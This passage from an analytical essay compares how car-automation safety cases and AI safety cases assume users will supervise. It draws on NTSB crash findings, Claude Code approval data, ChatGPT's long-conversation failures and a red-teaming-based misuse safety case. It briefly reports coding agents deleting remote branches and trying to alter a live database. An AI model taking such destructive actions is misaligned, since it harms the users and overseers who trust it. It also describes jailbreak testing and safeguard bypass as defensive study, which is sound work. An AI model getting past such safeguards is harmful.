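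Tesla said the crash could have happened only if the driver was not paying attention to the road. The NTSB agreed that he was probably distracted. That explains why he didn't prevent the crash, but it doesn't show that Tesla had reason to expect drivers in his position to prevent one.

On 1 March 2019, nearly three years after Williston, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove at 69 mph under a trailer that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The crash again sheared off the roof and killed the driver. As at Williston, the truck driver had failed to yield and the car driver did not react. This time the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* lists two further contributing failures. Tesla had not limited the system to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA had not developed a way to verify that carmakers set such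 limits. The NTSB had recommended both measures in 2017. The misuse was foreseeable by 2019 because someone had already died in almost the same way.

### Tempe: a supervisor who was paid to watch

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The person behind the wheel was a trained employee whose job was to supervise the car.

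The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the system ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber also had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

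The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. Because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's, the company had also switched off the car's own emergency braking, which left the operator as the only protection.

Uber's argument assumed that an attentive operator could prevent a crash and that the operator would be attentive. The NTSB's calculations support the first assumption, since an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering. But this operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds without a break on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. She looked up about one second before impact and began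 to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Uber had trained its operators for hazards such as jaywalking pedestrians. It had also banned phone use and installed cameras that filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second operator in each car because a new tablet made it easier to record events. The remaining operator had to do both jobs, without a colleague who might notice that she was watching television.

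The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the drug-impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber later went back to putting two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. These reports would let Uber measure operators' attention, which it had previously only required by rule. A hospital that cites its doctors' training and professional duty but never checks how they read the letters is relying on their attention without measuring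 it, as Uber did before the crash.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia: a camera that watched the driver

Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, had two of the safeguards the NTSB had asked other makers to adopt. The hands-free mode worked only on highways Ford had approved, and a camera tracked where the driver was looking. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise still hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

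The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows how each driver could be inattentive without the camera system noticing. It issued a warning after five seconds of looking away from the road, but even a very short glance back restarted the count. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver's gaze moved as follows:

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
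|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total, and never long enough at a time to recognise a stopped car, but the system classified him as attentive. It had warned him about longer lapses 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, expects a warning once a driver's glances away add up to 10 seconds within 30, and it restarts the count only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. Under that rule, he would probably have received another warning.

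In the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded the driver facing forward for the last five seconds before impact, with a rectangular object in her hand. When investigators seated another person in the same position and had him look at a phone resting on top of the steering wheel, the system classified his gaze as directed at the windshield. This weakness in gaze detection was only one of several factors, as the driver was also impaired by alcohol and travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone.

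Both crashes occurred in conditions where the car was least able to help. To avoid braking for bridges and signs, Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. The manual did not mention this. Emergency braking was a separate system, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such systems to respond with enough confidence to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. Drivers had to compensate for this weakness, but many did not know about it.

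Better instructions would not have been enough. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash, or in its earlier Level 2 investigations. As in Volvo's experiments, watching the car drive well can outweigh what drivers have been told. The NTSB therefore recommended that Ford's cars warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. It also recommended that Ford require emergency braking to stay on during BlueCruise, and set tighter limits on speeding.

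According to KVIA, a Texas television station, a Ford spokesperson responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is a fair point about the hardware but, as at Williston, the absence of a broken part does not show that the design was adequate for the drivers who would use it.

NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy went further in Associated Press' *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety* (2026), saying that hands-free systems are convenient but do not improve safety, because people who use them often pay less attention. Two crashes alone could not establish this, but IIHS also found no clear safety benefit in crash records. NHTSA has its own investigation of BlueCruise, which it upgraded in January 2025, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes*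 (2026).

### The Autopilot recall and Full Self-Driving

After investigating hundreds of crashes involving Autopilot, NHTSA concluded in 2024 that there was a critical gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and that it did too little to keep them engaged. During the investigation, in December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads, for a software update meant to make drivers pay more attention when using Autopilot. The update made alerts more prominent and added more checks.

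In April 2024, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the remedy worked, because cars with the new software had also crashed. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. If users can switch off a safeguard, the maker must also assume that the people who most need it will keep it on.

NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that can obey traffic signals and change lanes but still requires the driver to supervise it. In October 2025, the agency opened an investigation of 2.9 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026, it escalated a separate investigation of 3.2 million cars over concerns that the system may fail to warn drivers when visibility is poor.

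Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a letter that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi sent to the US transportation secretary in September 2026. The letter cited 43 videos, collected by NBC News, of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla. Seventeen of the videos were from 2026. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to interfere with it.

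The videos do not show how often drivers fall asleep, and some of the people in them may have been pretending. But a sleeping driver is a standard example of indirect misuse, and Tesla can look in its own data to see how often it happens.

### The makers' defence

Tesla says that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. Ford told drivers in its manual that they were responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times. The drivers in these crashes disregarded those warnings. Like terms of use, warnings may help settle who is responsible, but they are not evidence that drivers will comply.

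Tesla also publishes figures that show fewer crashes per mile with its systems in use than without them. The comparison is not fair, because people use driver assistance most on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and they often take over when driving becomes difficult. A fair comparison would be strong evidence, because it would count the crashes that automation prevents as well as those that inattention causes, but it needs mileage for similar roads, drivers and cars. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles driven with such systems on. In 2026 the NTSB closed that recommendation as "unacceptable action" and replaced it with narrower ones.

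Raw crash counts can be unfair to Tesla too. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85% of the total. Nine other makers reported fewer than ten each. But Tesla's cars can notify the company of a crash automatically, which is how it learned of 83% of its reported incidents. Ford learned of one of its two fatal BlueCruise crashes from a message board post and of the other from an NTSB inquiry. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably misses many crashes, so a maker with few reports may know less about its drivers.

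Drivers' own accounts can also be misleading. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using driver assistance, while a Tesla executive said the driver had pressed the accelerator. In July, investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

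The finding that the driver pressed the accelerator supports Tesla's view that people sometimes blame the software for what a driver did. A reviewer should not count the crash as a simple failure of supervision. But the finding does not explain why he pressed the pedal, and a carmaker still has to decide how the car should respond when a driver accelerates towards an obstacle.

In 2025, a federal jury in Miami heard a similar case, *Benavides v. Tesla*. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it while Autopilot was on. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her companion. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault. The jury assigned him the larger share of the fault but held Tesla responsible for the rest and ordered it to pay punitive damages.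 Tesla said it would appeal.

The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held liable even when the driver made an obvious mistake. A safety case that relies only on the driver being responsible may therefore not protect the company even from liability. The verdict does not establish how much inattention other manufacturers must plan for, because the jury considered one crash and one set of evidence.

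### Warning signs before the crashes

Several weaknesses were visible in the designs or the companies' own records before anyone died:

| Warning sign | Example | What a reviewer could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| A limit appears only in the manual | Autopilot worked on roads that the manual ruled out | If the car can recognise the road, why does it not enforce the limit? |
| A brief action resets the check | A touch on the wheel or a glance at the road restarted the count | How little can a driver do without triggering a warning? |
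| The company records behaviour but rarely looks | Uber seldom reviewed its cabin video | What did operators do on 20 randomly chosen trips? |
| The company removes a backup | Uber withdrew the second operator and disabled the Volvo's braking | What evidence shows that one person can make up for both? |
| A similar failure has already happened | Delray Beach repeated Williston | What has changed in the design since then? |

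A reviewer could have answered the second question about Ford's system without a test drive. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and glanced back at the road for 0.2 seconds would never reach the five-second limit. The system would treat the driver as attentive even though they were watching the road only 4% of the time.

Uber's test cars had been involved in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the death in Tempe, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but in one, the operator had to take control to avoid a head-on crash. Uber could have read that incident as evidence that its operators were alert, or as a warning that a car could crash if its operator was not paying attention.

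Uber could also have cited its cars' roughly 50,000 trips on the Tempe route. But even 50,000 trips without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that fatal crashes happen less than once in about 17,000 trips. To find out whether the operators had been watching the road, someone at Uber would have had to watch the cabin video.

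## What happens when AI users do not behave as assumed

Uber had to film the operators of its self-driving test cars to find out whether they watched the road. AI developers often already have comparable records of their users, because chatbot conversations pass through their servers and a coding agent can record each time a user approves an action. Courts and business customers hold other evidence of how users behave. How soon anyone notices that an assumption about users is false depends on who has these records and whether they check them.

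### Court filings that nobody checked

Courts keep receiving filings that cite cases that do not exist, even though lawyers should be good at checking AI output. They have professional training and opponents who are looking for their mistakes, and they can look up a case to see whether it exists.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, typically a citation. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal-technology vendor. Charlotin had counted 1,352 in April, so the database grew by between four and five cases a day.

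These figures cannot show what share of filers check their citations, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI, and a lawyer who spots a fake case and deletes it leaves no record. The database also misses fakes that no court noticed. Some of the growth may come from wider use of AI or from more suspicious judges. But anyone whose safety case assumed that nearly everyone would check would have to explain more than 2,000 exceptions.

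Publicity has not solved the problem. The programmer Simon Willison hoped that the first widely reported case, in 2023, would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, but he later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

Judges hold whoever files a brief responsible for the AI errors in it. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes one judge who wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse". The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. In another case, Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that invented citations waste the opponent's time and money, and can damage the reputation of judges falsely named as having written the cited opinions. The errors may therefore harm people who had no chance to check the AI's work.

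UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new court rule that requires filings to include a signed statement that the authorities they cite exist. This gives courts a clearer basis for punishing careless lawyers, but a lawyer can sign the statement without checking. Lawyers who use specialised research software still need to check its output, because in a 2025 study cited by the library, legal tools that retrieve real documents produced false material 17% to 33% of the time.

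Judges see only the failures that reach court, but developers could have seen this one coming earlier. They can ask a model for thousands of citations and look them up automatically, which shows how much checking the user would have to do. A company that sells legal software can also record how often lawyers open a cited case before they export a draft. Some lawyers will read the case elsewhere, so an unopened link does not prove neglect, but a draft with 20 citations and no opened links is a reason to ask whether the lawyer checked them.

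### What a 97% approval rate means

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve commands before it ran them. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues that such a high rate suggests many people click through by reflex.

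The rate alone does not prove that. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 commands are dangerous:

| User | Harmless commands rejected | Dangerous commands rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and judges perfectly | 0 | 10 | 99% |
| Never reads | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects commands only as a matter of taste | 30 | 0 | 97% |

The perfect reviewer approves almost as many commands as the one who never reads them, because most commands are harmless. The third user matches Anthropic's figure without stopping anything dangerous. A safety case needs an estimate of the share of dangerous commands that users reject, and the overall approval rate barely depends on that share.

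Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that users are willing to refuse. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command to list some files, so the gap could exist even if they read both with equal care.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

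If a safety case assumed that users would catch 90% of dangerous commands but they caught only 13.6%, more than eight times as many dangerous commands would get through as it predicted. Real developers may catch more, since the testers had no project of their own to lose. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

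Anthropic published these results in an announcement promoting an alternative, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a commercial reason to show that manual review works badly. Willison accepts that constant approval requests are unlikely to produce safe behaviour, but notes that the automated check still let 11% through. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, so safety in those cases depends on human attention. The experiment did not test whether people are more careful when they know the stakes are high.

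Many users had also turned off some or all of the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. An approval rate counts only the prompts that appear, so it leaves out the sessions with the least review.

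These settings were an early sign that the assumption was failing, and Anthropic could see them without running an experiment. Its customers could have counted them too, at least on company computers. But someone had to plant dangerous commands to find out how well the remaining reviewers performed, as the hospital would plant errors in its letters.

### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users rely less on manual approval but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with about 9% for experienced users.

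Anthropic concludes that experienced users have not necessarily stopped supervising, but now let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since a programmer who has watched an agent for months may know which moments need attention. The Decoder interprets the same data more sceptically, stressing that interventions rose only a little.

Users' reasons for interrupting agents weaken the case that they actively monitor them. In a sample that Claude itself classified, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. A user who stops an agent because it is slow would not necessarily notice it deleting the wrong files.

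Users may also be unable to stop an agent in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and a user may well leave the desk during one that long. Even someone who is watching cannot interrupt a deletion that takes a fraction of a second. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to alter the structure of a live database.

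The comparison is also weak because people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may have trusted it more from the start. Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent is performing better. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

To tell skilled supervision from fading attention, Anthropic would have to measure how often users at each level of experience stopped Claude Code's harmful actions in time. It has the session records, but people or another model would first have to identify the harmful actions in them.

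### Safeguards that worked in short conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in "common, short exchanges" than in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training could degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that broke its safety rules.

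OpenAI published this after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. It acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for life advice, coaching and support as well as for search, coding and writing. In a separate statement, OpenAI admitted that its 4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

A safety case based on short exchanges implicitly assumes that users won't have longer conversations than the evidence covers. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to one message in 1,000 from people in distress. The chance of at least one unsafe answer is 0.5% in a conversation with five such messages and 39% in one with 500. This calculation assumes that the model performs equally well throughout. If its safeguards weaken as the conversation grows, the real figure would be higher.

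Long conversations may be a small share of the total, so an average over all conversations could look reassuring even if the long ones go badly. People who confide in a chatbot for hours may also be more vulnerable than those who ask for a recipe, so the developer needs a separate result for long conversations.

OpenAI has since changed its tests and its models. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that a further change improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% on ChatGPT's default model at the time. It still described risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

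Relative improvements like this do not show how much harm remains. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so if one in a million received a dangerous answer each week, that would be more than 900 people a week.

The early warning sign was that the conversations OpenAI tested differed in length from the ones people had. OpenAI could have compared the two lengths using its own records, but parents, doctors and outside researchers could not see either one.

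### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in spring 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first case of its kind against the company.

The family alleges that a product their son first used for homework became a "suicide coach" and isolated him from people close to him. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, the family says in its lawsuit that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its messages to him, six times as often as he did in his own. Among other claims, the family argues that ChatGPT was a defective product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that this claim depends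 on whether a product performs as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Its response in November 2025 said that, to the extent that anything could count as a cause, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) lists the terms that OpenAI cited, which prohibit use by teenagers without a parent's or guardian's consent, use for suicide or self-harm, and attempts to bypass protective measures.

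Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cites the conversations themselves, saying that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family's complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. OpenAI submitted the transcripts to the court under seal.

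No trial has settled these disputes. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the case with others against OpenAI. In early 2026, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted that the court had not yet resolved whether OpenAI owed the family a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused the death. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that lawyers at a July hearing expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to at least 50. In October, the plaintiffs' side expected four new suits to join the proceeding, and eight states filed separate cases (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

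### Was the misuse foreseeable?

The court will apply American law, not the car standards, but their concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse helps separate claims that OpenAI combines in its response. A use can breach the terms and be unintended but easy to predict.

"Unforeseeable use" is the hardest of these claims to defend. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with supportive language to people who want to hurt themselves. It also built in referrals to crisis lines. OpenAI therefore foresaw, at least in general terms, that people who want to hurt themselves would use its models.

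A company can foresee that people in crisis will use its chatbot without knowing that its safeguards will fail them after many messages. OpenAI acknowledged that weakness months after Adam's death, and its statement that it had "learned over time" does not show when it found out. The date may matter in court because, in a related federal case about harm to others, Judge Seeborg wrote that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a company knew about, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*.

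Even with a parental-consent term, OpenAI should have expected teenagers to sign up without asking their parents, and it did not introduce parental controls until September 2025. The ban on use for self-harm is similarly weak, since a person in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to consult the terms of use.

OpenAI has a better argument if Adam deliberately bypassed its protections. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate violations, and no developer can promise that a safeguard will withstand every user who tries to defeat it. But the argument is weaker if the bypass was easy. If a distressed teenager could get past a safeguard in ordinary conversation, the developer should have expected others to do so too.

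Even if OpenAI failed to plan for a predictable use, that failure may not have caused Adam's death. His history may support the company's position on causation, while his family's account of how the conversations developed may support theirs. Outsiders cannot yet read the full record that both sides draw on.

The more than 100 referrals are evidence for both sides. They suggest that ChatGPT often responded to the danger as OpenAI intended. But they also mean that the same person's conversations had repeatedly shown signs of a crisis, and the response had not kept him safe. The Tesla at Williston likewise repeated a warning without changing what the driver did.

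A stronger response also has drawbacks. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If people expected a chatbot to alert someone whenever they mentioned suicide, some might stop talking about it. These are good reasons to design an intervention carefully, with clinicians, and to measure whether it helps, but they do not justify assuming that a person who ignored 99 referrals will act on the hundredth.

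If OpenAI's account is right, its logs contained a warning sign before the death: repeated referrals to one user, which only OpenAI could have counted. Parents began to receive safety notifications only with the controls introduced that September.

### When a business stands between developer and user

Developers also set conditions for the businesses that build on their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas such as medicine, employment and credit.

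Developers have trouble checking whether businesses comply. Anthropic's February 2026 study examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers built on its models. Of these, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard. But Claude made these estimates from single actions, without seeing the rest of the customer's system. A business might have a reviewer Anthropic cannot see, or an approval step that an employee has replaced with a script.

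The payroll software company Gusto shows how a business can drift away from a developer's advice. Anthropic calls running Claude Code with all permission checks off "unsafe in most situations", and the command for doing so contains the word "dangerously". Anthropic says fatigue with permission prompts was still pushing Gusto's engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Gusto then adopted the automated check.

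This is a mild example. Anthropic offers the setting, so using it goes against the company's advice but is not prohibited, and Anthropic reports no resulting harm. Anthropic presents the case as a customer success and does not say how many engineers had switched off the checks. But engineers under pressure to finish their work could abandon human review one session at a time, without anyone in Gusto's management having to decide to do so.

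The share of sessions with checks switched off would have revealed the drift. For Claude Code, both the business and Anthropic can measure that share. When a business builds its own agent, it may be the only one with a record of who approved what, so a developer that relies on those approvals has to make sharing the records a condition of access to its model.

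## Arguing about users who intend harm

Engineers who switch off an agent's permission checks usually just want to finish their work. Other users want to cause harm, and ISO 21448 does not cover them. Car makers deal with attackers under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). Its definition of a "cybersecurity case" closely matches the definition of a safety case.

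An AI safety case often has to cover both users who intend harm and users who don't, and evidence about one group may be useless for the other. Suppose the hospital has shown that its doctors catch 95% of the dangerous errors in AI-drafted letters. Someone who breaks into the system to harm a patient will choose a wrong dose that looks right, so the 95% figure, which was measured on typical errors, does not apply.

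### How car makers rate an attack

ISO/SAE 21434 rates risk by an attack's impact and its feasibility, meaning how easy it is to carry out. Engineers may choose their own rating method, but one of the standard's examples adds up points for five obstacles, and a high total means low feasibility. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) sets out the scale, and the table shows it applied to an invented attack on a car's computer.

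| Obstacle | First attacker, own car | Follower, own car | Follower, someone else's car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the computer | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
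| Total | 27 | 8 | 18 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | Medium |

The computer is equally well protected in every column, but the rating jumps from very low to high once someone has published the attack. It falls to medium if a person following the published attack has to reach a stranger's car unnoticed. Breier and Hou rated four hardware attacks and found that three changed rating with circumstances like these. One could receive any of the four ratings.

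The standard's other two example methods have the opposite flaw. They rate every attack that needs physical access as very low, even if the maker left the computer unprotected. Breier and Hou propose that engineers assume a component has no resistance to an attack until they have the required evidence, which in some cases must come from a test.

A hostile chatbot user is usually in the same position as a car owner attacking their own car, with the product at home and no time limit. Once someone posts a jailbreak, other users can copy it. Besides how feasible an attack is, an AI developer needs to know how many people will try it and how long each will persist. The car scale doesn't estimate either, so it can't produce a figure for expected harm.

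### An example safety case for safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from AISI, try to supply that figure in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They use "misuse" to mean malicious use. They imagine a developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could give real help to someone planning large-scale harm, so the developer cannot argue that the model is too weak to help such a person.

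The top claim is that, with its safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected harm above a set threshold. Three claims support it:

1. The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
2. As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk along that route stays below the threshold.
3. The developer will keep the safeguards in place.

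A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and adds software that screens requests and answers. The developer also checks users' identities, bans those who keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It pays people who report jailbreaks and updates its defences every 24 hours.

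### What the paid testers measure

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask. Paid testers then try to get useful answers despite the safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after a given amount of time. The developer scores every answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. The developer then uses these records to estimate how much extra time an attacker would need because of the safeguards.

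The estimate is safe to use only if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers. The hypothetical developer hires contractors with proven skill at defeating safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the others. The contractors should not own shares in the company, because a shareholder could gain from a release and might not try hard. They may use anything available to a novice and work through the requests in any order, though a real attacker would need the answers in a useful sequence.

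Constant bans would interrupt the testers and make their results erratic, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. In the main test, testers who would have lost their accounts keep them but receive a time penalty. A second team measures how long a banned user takes to return despite the identity checks, and experts adjust that time to account for illegal methods the team cannot try. If a tester would have been banned five times and each return took four days, the developer would add 20 days to that tester's time.

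### From effort to expected harm

Whether 20 extra days would stop an attacker depends on the attacker's persistence. Clymer and colleagues combine the two in a formula for yearly risk:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

In symbols, this is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from each success. The function *p(t)* is the chance that an attacker who puts in time *t* succeeds, and *f(t)* is the distribution of that time across attackers. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers, from those who quit after three weeks to those who carry on for a year.

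The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference between the two values, called the uplift, has to stay below the threshold. The paper's formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, apparently by mistake.

The calculation treats safeguards as time the attacker loses. If an attacker does 30 days of useful work and loses another 60 to the safeguards, the chance of success after 90 days is the same as it would have been after 30 days with an assistant without safeguards.

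All the numbers in the following example are invented. There are 20 attempts a year, each success causes $100 million of damage, and attackers lose two days to the safeguards for every day of useful work. The percentages in the last three columns are chances of success.

| Attackers give up after | Share of attackers | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
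| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.65% |
| Expected damage per year | | $4 million | $50 million | $13 million |

Safeguards reduce the expected damage the assistant adds from $46 million a year to $9 million, just under a threshold of $10 million. Attackers who quit after a month get only about ten days of useful work out of the safeguarded assistant, less than the two weeks any success requires.

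Suppose the experts misjudged how long attackers persist, and 20% carry on for a year while only 50% stop after a month. The added damage rises to $15 million, well over the threshold, even though the model, the safeguards and the testers' results are the same.

### Which assumptions could fail

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the formula. They acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The table adds a seventh, the experts' estimate of persistence.

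| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time | The assistant encourages more people to try | Too low |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers learn from one another | Too low |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They change their plans when a request fails | Either way |
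| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | Extra requests speed up their work | Too low |
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | Some kinds of harm take days | Too low |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It also makes a successful attack more damaging | Too low |
| Experts know how long attackers persist | Attackers are more, or less, determined than experts think | Either way |

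The assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed is doubtful because people are more likely to try something that has become easier. If the assistant in the example raised the number of attempts from 20 to 30 a year, it would add $15.5 million in expected damage instead of $9 million.

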